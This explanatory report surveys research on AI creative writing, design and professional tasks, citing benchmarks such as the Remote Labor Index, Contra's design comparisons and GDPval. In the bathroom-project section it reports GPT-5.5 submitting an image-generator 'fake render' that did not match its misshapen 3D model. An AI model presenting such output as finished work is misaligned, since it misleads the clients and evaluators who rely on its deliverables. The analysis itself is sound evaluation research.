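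Fine-tuning seems to have worked largely by removing the habits that make AI prose recognizable. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the excerpts written from a prompt alone and 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Without fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose an excerpt the higher Pangram scored its likelihood of being AI-written, and clichés accounted for part of this effect. After fine-tuning, this effect largely disappeared. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the writers in the study would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't cover the considerable human work of turning raw text into a publishable book.

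These results complicate both of the main explanations for AI's weaknesses, lack of context and lack of a good check on its work. Lack of context can hardly explain why experts disliked the excerpts written from a prompt, because the writers had the same prompt. And the model improved without a good check, since the researchers had no program that could grade prose and used no rewards in training. They only trained it to reproduce an author's passages from summaries, and it learned enough tacit knowledge to win over expert readers. This method relied on passages the 30 authors had already written, and no such passages exist for a voice that a writer is still inventing.

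### Whose idea of "better"?

The readers in the study often disagreed with one another. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of the excerpts written without fine-tuning, kappa was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among general readers. If each group had split its choices evenly overall, two experts would have picked the same excerpt about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

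General readers' preference for the AI was real, since it was based on thousands of judgements, but it barely helps predict which of two excerpts a particular reader will prefer. The low kappa doesn't show whether readers had strong but different tastes or found the excerpts about equally good and chose more or less at random. Either way, a claim that an AI text is "better" has to specify which readers prefer it, unlike a claim that a proof is correct.

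After the models were fine-tuned, the experts' agreement about quality rose to a kappa of 0.67, while the general readers' reached only 0.12. The experts usually preferred the same excerpt in a pair, and slightly more than half the time it was the AI's. Both the people and the models must have written some clearly good excerpts and some clearly weak ones.

The companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon examines the reasons readers gave, using the same 28 experts but a smaller group of 131 general readers. The general readers mostly praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One found the sentences unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, although long sentences were characteristic of his style. The experts' explanations were longer, averaging 126 words against 79, and discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and particular lines. Experts who judged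 the same pair often identified the same strength or fault.

This suggests that expert taste is more than personal whim. But the experts' agreement may partly reflect their similar training, and some of them wondered how it had affected them. One said that students arrive at MFA programmes having read the same books, and another compared the programmes' effect on style to that of AI.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon report the majority vote of three experts on each pair of excerpts, which makes the preferences look more decisive than individual votes would. The majority preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs before fine-tuning and the AI excerpt in 62% afterwards.

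### What the writers said afterwards

A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the 28 writers took part in hour-long interviews. Each had received 15 pairs of excerpts in advance. In ten pairs, a judge had preferred the AI's excerpt to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred the AI's excerpt to a colleague's.

Many writers were shaken. One was "pretty horrified" at having failed to recognise AI writing. Another, who often edits school essays, had thought they were good at spotting it. A third, who had been confident about imitating Roxane Gay, whom they admired, began to doubt their own grasp of language. Another went back to their own work to look for something a machine couldn't mimic.

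Some also reconsidered how they had judged. One admitted that they had looked mainly for readability, and had perhaps chosen the easier excerpt over the more unusual one. Others decided that writing was valuable less for the finished prose than for the process, as a way of seeing or thinking.

The worry about readability deserves to be taken seriously, even though the writers adopted their new criteria only after learning that they had picked the machine, and may have been rationalising. A reader who has 450 words and no surrounding story may well favour whatever reads most smoothly at first, and another interviewee said much the same of short pieces without context. The interviews also covered only pairs that the AI had won, and a writer who had seen its failures as well might have been less alarmed.

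### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026 Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson of the *New York Times* published a quiz that asked readers which of two short passages read better. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI's text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, who treat the result as independent support for their own findings.

The blog post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* recorded how readers split on each of the five pairs of passages in a quiz. Each pair had one passage by a well-known human author and one by Claude Opus 4.5.

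| Human passage | Share preferring the AI's |
|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 48% |

These shares average 51%, slightly below the 54%, perhaps because the post's figures come from a different stage of the count. The AI's lead came entirely from the Sagan passage, which is popular science and the only one of the five written mainly to explain something. Without it, the average falls to 48%, so readers slightly preferred the human authors on fiction and poetry.

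The 86,000 readers chose to take part, so they don't represent the public or even the newspaper's subscribers. The test also used only five pairs of passages, and having more readers can't make up for that. Claude selected the human passages itself, as the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out, and not all of them were especially good. The post adds that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them immediately. FlowingData (2026), a site about data and statistics, notes that isolated short passages don't require sustained coherence and expects longer ones to favour human writers for now.

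Max Read makes a more basic criticism in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, published in his newsletter, Read Max. He argues that most people want to prefer human writing, so they guess which passage is human and then say they like it better. If they wrongly think smooth prose is human and odd prose is artificial, they will vote for the AI by mistake. Read cites a 2024 experiment in which people identified AI poems correctly only 46.6% of the time. A score below 50% suggests they could tell the two kinds of poem apart but mistook which was which.

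If this is right, blind comparisons partly measure people's beliefs about AI, and the results will change as those beliefs do. This probably doesn't explain everything, since the experiment *Know Your Author* (2026) found that revealing a short story's author to readers made no reliable difference to their ratings. Read also points out that developers train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers, so a quiz in this format tests almost exactly what the models were trained to do.

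Close reading doesn't settle how good AI writing is. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* argues that each sentence in Mantel's passage about the power of concealment gives a reason for the one before, while Claude's rival passage, about a man who writes letters with several meanings, just makes one assertion after another. A commenter on the post disagreed and called Claude's passage really good because, like the letters it describes, it has several meanings.

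### From a page to a book

A novelist has to control plot, characters and voice over tens of thousands of words. Literary translation is a useful halfway case because the novelist has already supplied the plot and characters, and the translator writes the prose.

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) compared published English translations of the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with new translations by AI agents. Each opening was about 8,000 words, or 30 pages, in English. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and drafted, reviewed and revised the text in several rounds. Fifteen keen readers each read both versions of two openings without knowing which was which. After a day's break, they compared the versions again in chunks of about 300 words.

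Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases after reading whole openings, a margin that could easily be due to chance. When they compared chunks, they preferred it in 522 of 772 cases (68%), a statistically significant difference. They also rated the human versions as smoother and more acceptable for publication. Still, they were keen to continue after 54% of the AI readings, compared with 66% of the human ones. They could hardly tell the versions apart, guessing correctly in 17 of 30 cases, but they tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human, as Read's argument predicts.

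The AI translations varied more in quality within a single book than the human ones did. A short excerpt could therefore show only the AI's best or worst work, while a reader of the whole book will see both.

Every automatic measure that Ferstler and colleagues tried, including AI judges, favoured the AI translations. This fits the prediction that AI judges' scores will outpace human preferences in work that is hard to check. But the result covers only one point in time, and a proper test would track both over several generations of models.

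Research on book-length fiction relies heavily on AI judges, because reading a novel takes a person many hours. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) uses only AI judging, and acknowledges that its judge may favour text from models in the judge's own family. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), an AI judge and human readers both scored 15 long AI stories. Their scores had a correlation of 0.55 overall (1 would be perfect) and only 0.38 for style and creativity. The AI judge's scores were also higher, by nearly six points out of 100.

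Human ratings of long books can also be unreliable. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) had people rate AI-written books, which averaged 49,000 words, by reading five sampled passages from each. The raters' agreement was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute this to the subjectivity of the task and the difficulty of following such long texts.

Length is becoming less of an obstacle. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls it a major limitation, but its chat data come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose replies averaged 385 words. Researchers now get much longer texts by having a model plan a book and write it in stages. Many models still need this kind of help. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) prompted its models chapter by chapter, and dropped several others because they repeated themselves, stopped early or switched languages.

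Pageshift Entertainment, a company with a commercial interest in the results, has tested newer models. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that the company trained on about 6,000 public-domain books. For each book, other models worked backwards from the text to a plan, with summaries of the whole story, its chapters and its scenes. The new model then learned to turn a short request into a plan, and the plan into the book's original prose.

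Pageshift compared its model's first chapters with those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 360 requests. The company considers AI judges unable to tell good writing from bad, so it used seven narrow criteria instead. A language model extracted facts from each chapter, and fixed rules determined whether the chapter passed. Pageshift's model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven criteria, but Opus 4.8 did best on three, including a clear opening situation and a consistent point of view. The most striking gap was in leaving a mystery unresolved at the end of the first chapter, which Pageshift's model did 32.2% of the time and the other two each did less than 8% of the time.

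Zierstek and colleagues suspect that assistant training is responsible, since it teaches models to answer questions and clear up uncertainty, while novelists often need to withhold information. This is plausible and consistent with the finding that fine-tuning on real books changes expert readers' minds. But the company designed the test, the scores don't come from readers, and leaving a mystery open doesn't by itself make a chapter interesting.

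People are already publishing books that contain a lot of AI text. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after an analysis suggested that AI had produced about 78% of it. The paper also reports that Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon as largely AI-generated, a share that had grown by 41% in a year. Some of the flagged novels may not be largely AI-generated, but the true share could also be higher, because Pangram rarely caught the fine-tuned excerpts. These figures don't measure how many readers finish or enjoy the books.

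### Sameness

Comparing one human text with one AI text can't show whether the AI writes much the same thing every time. A reader might enjoy one AI story but be tired of similar ones by the twentieth.

Russell and colleagues looked for this in 61,608 stories of about 5,000 words each. They started with 10,272 published short stories and had a model write a prompt that could have led to each one. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote a story from every prompt. Gemini 3 Flash, another of the five, recorded 304 features of each story, such as how often the plot jumps in time and whether the protagonist's choices decide the ending.

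A program could distinguish human stories from AI ones using only features of the storytelling, not style. It scored 93.2% on a measure that accounts for both false alarms and misses. These are some of the largest differences.

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Emotion comes mainly through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
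| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

The habit of explaining the theme resembles Pageshift's finding that AI writing resolves mysteries early, though the two teams used different methods. Both results suggest that the models tend not to leave things unsaid.

All five models were more like one another than any of them was like the human authors. Measured on these features, the human stories were also about 22% more spread out than a typical model's. The models still had individual habits. GPT-5.4 often used gossip to move the plot along, and Claude's stories escalated the least.

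This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human stories came from many authors, so they would vary more than the work of any one writer. Editors had also selected them for anthologies. The models received only a premise and were not encouraged to be unusual. A novelist who wrote 10,272 stories from other people's premises would probably repeat themselves too. The comparison is still realistic for readers, because a few models can write for millions of people, while each novelist produces a book every year or two.

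Some of the sameness is easy to remove. Chakrabarty and colleagues' 30 fine-tuned models wrote in 30 different voices, most of them convincingly. The plots may be harder to vary. Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and similar faults, and the program still identified the results almost as well as before. They didn't test whether fine-tuning on novels varies the plots as well as the prose.

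### Imitation and having something to say

One objection to the fine-tuning results is that imitating a known author is different from coming up with something worth writing about. Each excerpt retold a passage that its author had already thought worth writing. For example, the prompt for Ottessa Moshfegh includes a narrator who buys a video recorder on 11 September 2001, replays the news footage for solace, and admires a woman leaping from the North Tower who looks like her lost friend. Moshfegh had already invented this scene, though turning it into 250 good words still takes skill.

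Chakrabarty and Dhillon answer that writers have always learned by imitation, and that the same content becomes quite different literature depending on the wording. The summary of a passage in the manner of Marilynne Robinson can't specify how her clauses build on one another or when an image should give way to a reflection, so the writer has to decide these things sentence by sentence. The human writers worked from the same summaries as the models, so the models had no advantage in content.

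Chakrabarty and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuned models had simply repeated what they had read, and found little overlap between the AI excerpts and the original passages. Russell and colleagues cite other work in which fine-tuning did lead models to recall copyrighted books word for word.

The reply is convincing about prose. Choosing words and rhythms is a large part of literary talent, and the models did it well enough to beat trained writers at the same exercise. But this doesn't show that a model can decide what is worth writing about. The paper acknowledges that excerpts of this length may not reflect plot, character development or structure. The other experiments don't show it either, because in all of them a person or an existing text supplied the starting point. The same is true in mathematics, where people posed the problems that AI solved.

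Several of the interviewed writers thought human writers would keep their advantage here. One said that new work needs an element of insight, and another that literature should offer new ways of understanding the world. To test this, researchers could ask novelists and models to write a complete story on a subject of their choice, and then ten more. Expert readers could then judge the ideas and the variety as well as the sentences.

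The objection matters a great deal for novelists, but it is less reassuring for the many people who write for clients, because someone else usually decides what they should say. A copywriter receives a brief, a ghostwriter receives another person's life story, and a speechwriter receives a position to defend. Much of their skill is in putting given content into a particular voice, which is close to what the fine-tuned models did for $81 per author.

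## How good is AI design work?

Designers mostly work from somebody else's brief, so a practical test of a design is whether the client would accept it. Researchers have applied that test to AI agents given complete freelance projects. In July 2026, the best agent passed about one time in six. But in a November comparison of designs for real client briefs, professional designers liked the work of several leading models almost as much as a human professional's. The models in the November comparison were newer, which explains some of the difference. The kind of design also matters, because AI does best when it can make the whole design by writing code or generating a single picture.

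### Real projects with real prices

The freelance projects belong to the Remote Labor Index, which the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding a few projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 fields. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

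Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work the professional delivered. An agent receives the brief and the files, and three human evaluators compare its version with the professional's from the viewpoint of a reasonable client. The agent succeeds if most of them think its version satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's version is allowed small flaws if the professional's has them too. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

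The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly all the AI work failed. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Better evidence comes from the researchers' own checks. The researchers re-examined every AI success, and they re-judged AI work from 50 random projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample of 50, the wrongful rejection rate could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score at the time.

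The choice of projects affects the scores in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and this exclusion lowers the scores. They also left out work that involves talking to clients, working in a team or waiting for results, as in search-engine marketing. Agents would probably do poorly at much of that work, so leaving it out raises the scores.

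Much of the index covers design in a broad sense, including animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, architecture and product design. It also covers audio, data analysis, translation and some contract law. The published scores give one rate for all 23 fields, so they can't show how often an agent succeeds in any one field, such as graphic design.

### From six projects to thirty-eight

The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* shows how quickly the best rate has risen. The last column gives each rate as a number of projects out of 240.

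| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (best in July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

Some reports from July, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls interrupted the testing after 218 projects. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, after the latest published scores, so the best current rate is probably higher.

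Better models explain only part of the rise. At launch, no agent could spend more than $30 on a project, and the average cost was $2.34. For the July tests, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor if needed, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, reviewed each piece of work, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center says this loop improved the results. The model clearly matters too, since Fable 5 did far better than GPT-5.5 in July with much the same setup.

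The Center capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two, because Fable 5 costs more to run. If every Fable 5 attempt had used the full $150, each success would have cost about $950, compared with the professionals' average price of $633. The true figure must be lower, since the caps were set at levels most projects would not reach. But a client would also need time and some expertise to work out which one of every six or so deliveries was good enough to use.

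### Early failures and successes

In 2025 many agents failed in ways that no professional would. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written comments on about 400 pieces of AI work into four kinds of fault. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some work had several faults.

| Fault | Share of AI work | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings built from basic shapes |
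| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Anyone can spot most of these faults without refined taste, such as an empty file or a video that stops after eight seconds. Automatic checks can also catch faults like these, so developers should be able to train them away fairly quickly.

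The few successes at launch were mostly in creative work, which counts against the old assumption that creative work would be automated last. Agents matched or beat the professionals on several audio projects, such as making sound effects for a retro video game and separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment. They also did well at writing reports, coding interactive charts, and making some logos and advertisements.

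One client wanted two Halloween advertisements for Facebook, and Manus produced an acceptable pair with an image generator. The client's brief included the recipe photographs, slogan and discount code, so Manus only had to decide the arrangement and mood. This success doesn't show that an agent could plan a campaign or create a brand's visual style.

### A ring, a tree surgeon and a bathroom

The Center for AI Safety has published three projects, each showing a professional's version alongside versions by GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Fable 5 did best or close to best on all three, but the Center judges that none of the model's versions would be acceptable as finished work.

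In the jewellery project, the client had an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wanted to see it with a marquise cut, a long oval with pointed ends. The designer had to deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than the older models', but the Center calls its rounded prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, low-effort and unprofessional. Jewellers often use V-shaped prongs at the tips of a marquise because the points chip easily. A jeweller would probably notice the rounded prongs in the picture, though a customer might not.

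The second client, a tree-care company, supplied only a recorded voiceover and wanted a 60-second animated advertisement to go with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed a very similar commission in 2025. Compared with earlier AI work, the newer models' animations were smoother, looked better and matched the voice more closely, but they still weren't good enough to deliver.

The third project was the most demanding. The client supplied a scanned plan of an apartment, photographs and measurements, and wanted an accurate floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Each newer AI model produced more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5's were the best. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but made it with an image generator. The 3D model the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

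A client could lose money by mistaking an image generator's picture for a successful design. A builder can't take dimensions from the picture, and a client who wanted to move the sink would have no usable model to change.

### The judge that could rank but not grade

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center also built an AI judge, an agent that opened both versions of a project in the relevant programs, inspected them as a client would and decided whether to accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness on four older models until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models.

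| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, used for tuning | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

On these figures, people accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's projects and the AI judge accepted about 43, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances (65%) must have been mistakes.

The Center's explanation is that judging this work properly takes the same skills as doing it. Catching GPT-5.5's fake render requires opening the 3D project and looking at the shapes in it. An agent that can't use the software well enough to model a bathroom probably can't use it well enough to inspect one.

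The tuning probably hid this weakness. Older models' work often had glaring faults, so a judge that detected only those could still accept about the right number of projects. Newer models make fewer glaring mistakes, and a larger share of their faults are hard to see. The judge could still rank the models well (its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking) because a model that makes fewer obvious mistakes usually makes fewer subtle ones too.

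The review loop in the July tests may have increased the share of faults that the judge missed. Another AI agent had already looked for faults in each piece of work and sent it back for correction before the judge saw it. If the reviewer and the judge tend to miss the same faults, the ones that survived the review are those the judge would overlook. The Center could test this by running the judge on work that the newer models produced without a reviewer.

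This result supports the prediction that, in work that is hard to check, AI judges' scores will rise faster than human acceptance. Between the older and newer models, the AI judge's acceptance rate rose about sixfold, while the human rate only doubled or a little more. However, poor software skills alone could explain the gap, even if the difficulty of defining good design played no part.

Adobe Research's *Agentic Design Review System* also reports a high correlation, 0.834, between its AI reviewer's ratings and people's on one collection of graphic designs. Such a reviewer is useful for sorting drafts, but it can still set the threshold for acceptable work in the wrong place, as the Center's judge did.

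### Why longer projects were not harder

In software, AI success usually falls as tasks get longer, so METR and others describe a model's ability by the length of task it can complete. The Center tried this on the Remote Labor Index, but it didn't work because success rates were flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased.

How long a design takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. An illustrator may need a whole day to paint a picture that an image generator can produce in under a minute. A trained musician can transcribe a short piece of music quickly, but the Center lists this among the jobs that current models can't do. Playtesting a real-time game is another, since the tester has to watch and react while it runs.

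Project length may still have a modest effect, because even Fable 5 had only 38 successes and professionals reported completion times for just 84% of the projects. But success did not clearly decline with length, which is a good reason not to apply forecasts based on software tasks to design. A model that can work alone on code for a week might still be unable to finish a two-hour job in a 3D program.

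### Websites and interfaces

AI has done much better in recent comparisons of websites and app screens, which models can build entirely in code. Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) uses 33 briefs from clients of Contra, a marketplace for freelancers. In 4,311 blind comparisons, 68 professional designers chose between two designs for the same brief. The 17 contestants included one set of human designs. These are some of the results.

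| Contestant | Rank | Win rate against all contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Gestalt (maker not disclosed) | 1 | 90% |
| Human designers | 2 | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 70% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15 | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 | 20% |

Fable 5.2's 73% win rate includes many wins against weaker models, so it doesn't measure how often Fable 5.2 beat the human designers. Contra Labs also gives each contestant an Elo rating, which can be used to estimate the result of any pairing. On the usual Elo scale, the ratings imply that designers would prefer the human design to Fable 5.2's about 54% of the time, and Gestalt's design to the human one about 75% of the time.

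Gestalt's result would be remarkable if it held up, but outsiders can't assess it properly without knowing what Gestalt is or how much human help went into its designs. Contra also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to its benchmark. With only 33 briefs and one human design for each, a few unusually good or weak human designs could change the top rankings. These win rates aren't comparable with the Remote Labor Index's automation rate, because a designer might prefer one of two designs and still think neither was ready for a client.

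Gemini 4 Argon, a strong general-purpose model, finished second to last, so a model that is strong in general isn't necessarily good at design. Kimi's win rate rose from 40% for K3 to 71% for K3.1 Pro, which suggests that developers can improve design quality a lot between versions.

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) examines variety as well as quality. The researchers work for Kombai, which makes design tools. They wrote 80 pairs of briefs for screens such as dashboards, forms and settings pages. The two briefs in each pair had the same purpose but came from different industries and called for different content. Fifteen models and a group of human designers worked on all 160 briefs.

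An AI system checked each design against a list of yes-or-no requirements. A program also scored how much pairs of designs differed in layout and colour, from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different).

| Measure | Models | Human designers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 93.4% to 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Difference from other models' designs for the same brief | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Difference between the designs for a pair of briefs | 0.58 | 0.90 |

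The best models met slightly more of the requirements than the human designers did. The models' most common faults were leaving out a button or other control the brief required and filling the screen with inconsistent sample data. Both faults are easy to check for, so they will probably become rarer.

The models' designs were much more alike than the human designs. When a brief's industry changed, a model typically kept much of its layout, while the human designs changed almost completely. GPT-6 Astra's designs differed the most from other models' designs but varied the least among themselves, so it seems to have a distinctive style that it uses for nearly everything.

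Different working conditions may explain part of the human advantage. The designers could browse public galleries and adapt designs they found there, while the models had only the brief and ran on default settings. A fairer test would give the models the same galleries, or tell them to avoid their usual layout. The program's scores are also imperfect, since it scored a pair of designs that people had labelled distinct above a pair they had labelled not distinct only about 85% of the time.

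A single client may not care that AI designs look alike. A clinic that wants a screen for tracking patients is probably happy with a conventional layout, which staff will find easy to learn. The similarity matters more to a company that wants customers to recognise its brand, and it becomes more obvious as more companies use the same few models. Tests of whether one client would accept one design can't detect this similarity.

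### Taste or tools?

An AI agent might produce a bad design because it can't tell good design from bad, or because it has a rough plan but can't carry it out in the software. These two causes lead to different forecasts. If checkable work is automated first, AI should master the software before it develops taste, because a program can confirm that a file opens or that a wall has the right length.

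The Remote Labor Index contains considerable evidence that tools are a problem. Many of the early failures were broken or incomplete files, and Mazeika and colleagues trace many others to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites. GPT-5 completed four projects using typed commands and only two controlling a screen with a mouse and keyboard, though that difference is too small to prove much. GPT-5.5's bathroom also fits this explanation, since an image generator could make a picture of an attractive bathroom but GPT-5.5 couldn't build one in 3D.

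Some AI design flaws that look like poor taste may occur because the model hasn't seen its own work. Karo Zieminski, who builds AI products, informally tested Fable 5.2 on seven small design jobs, including a poster, a logo and a set of icons. Zieminski (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers*, reports that the model writes the coordinates of each shape without seeing the result, and that sending back one screenshot fixes most of the problems. Although these were only one person's tests, they show a real handicap, which extends to animation: the model can't watch motion, so it has to review it from still frames.

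Other evidence points to taste. The research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 a graphic to design, along with many examples of its house style. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, show the result next to an Epoch designer's. Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a cluttered graph, while the designer made a clean, simple chart. Software is an unlikely explanation, because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The harder part was deciding what to leave out. Two newer models have not closed the gap on Epoch's work tasks as a whole, which include research and data analysis as well as graphics. Neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

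Taste may consist of several abilities. *AUV-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can score an interface's appearance, identify what is wrong with it, repair it and design a new one. Current models have some competence but struggle to pinpoint faults, and their skill at judging interfaces doesn't consistently match their skill at making them. A model that reliably picks the better of two posters might therefore design poor ones.

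Missing context could also explain some of the failures. The researchers checked that each brief in the Remote Labor Index was sufficient to complete the project, but they told the agents at launch not to ask questions. Epoch's designer would have known the organisation's readers and heard colleagues' opinions of earlier charts. A lack of such context could well explain a cluttered graph, though it's hard to believe it explains a misshapen 3D model.

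Experiments that split the work between people and AI could separate taste from software skill.

| Experiment | If software is the problem | If taste is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| An AI makes every design decision and a human operator carries them out | Clients accept far more of the work | Acceptance hardly changes |
| A human art director makes the decisions and an AI carries them out | Acceptance hardly changes | Clients accept far more of the work |
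| An AI makes ten versions, then either the AI or a professional picks one | Few of the ten are usable, whoever picks | The professional's pick succeeds much more often |

The human operator would have to follow instructions literally, which is difficult because a skilled person tends to straighten a crooked line without thinking. The results would probably also vary by field. An agent might need better visual judgment for logos and better software skills for floor plans.

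The index's evaluators write down a reason for every verdict, so its developers could run an easier test with material they already have. They could give a model clear pictures of its rejected work from every relevant angle and ask it to list the faults. If it listed the same faults as the evaluators, it would have enough taste to see what was wrong, and the remaining problem would be fixing it. If it found no faults, better software skills would not be enough.

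## Does AI do worse on judgement across other professions?

Evidence from design alone can't settle whether judgement itself is the obstacle for AI, because weak taste and weak software skills are hard to tell apart there. If judgement is the obstacle, AI should also do worse at a manager's or a lawyer's work than at a programmer's. Two large tests cover enough occupations to test this. AI didn't do clearly better in fields with checkable work in either, though the way the researchers built the tests could hide a difference. In medicine, forecasting and persuasion, where people pay experts largely for their judgement, AI systems now match or beat professionals in direct comparisons.

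### Forty-four occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from 44 mainly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. The occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, concierges and film editors. For each one, experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks based on their own past work, or 1,320 in total. The tasks are requests, usually with files attached, and take a professional about seven hours on average. One task for audio technicians, which appears on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, is to draw a one-page plan of a touring band's stage, showing where every microphone, amplifier and speaker goes, with numbered lists of the inputs and outputs.

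OpenAI tests models on 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Experts in each occupation rank unlabelled work by models and professionals, and spend more than an hour on the average comparison. The usual score is the share of comparisons a model wins or ties, so a model can score 50% while winning far fewer than half.

In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Gizmodo listed its strongest and weakest occupations.

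| Occupation | Claude Opus 4.1's wins and ties |
|---|---|
| Counter and rental clerks | 81% |
| Shipping, receiving and inventory clerks | 76% |
| Industrial engineers | 17% |
| Film and video editors | 17% |
| Audio and video technicians | 2% |

Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* suggests that models did well when the prompt contained all the context, and less well in occupations that involve client relationships, reading between the lines or judgement calls. Financial managers fit this pattern, since the models struggled with their tasks. But the models did some of their best work on the tasks of sales managers, who also depend heavily on relationships. The technicians don't fit either, because much of a stage plan is easy to check, such as whether the drummer's speaker is in the right place. The lowest scores came from work with sound, video and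 engineering, so tools and file formats may explain more of the variation than judgement does.

The score for any one occupation is also uncertain because it rests on only five tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 45 comparisons per occupation. The technicians' 2% is therefore a single win or tie out of 45.

More surprisingly, Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 14% on plain text, compared with 48% on PowerPoint files, 46% on PDFs and 45% on Excel files, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). GPT-5 scored 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files. These figures probably include ties, since Claude's scores average out close to its overall score.

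LLMs ought to do best on plain text. The Decoder suspects that neat layouts impressed the graders even when the content was no better, which would mean the higher scores for other formats partly reflect formatting. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the file types aren't directly comparable. Some graders may also have recognised the models, since OpenAI's often used em dashes and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. These signs are easier to notice in an email than in a spreadsheet.

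### From 48% to 85%

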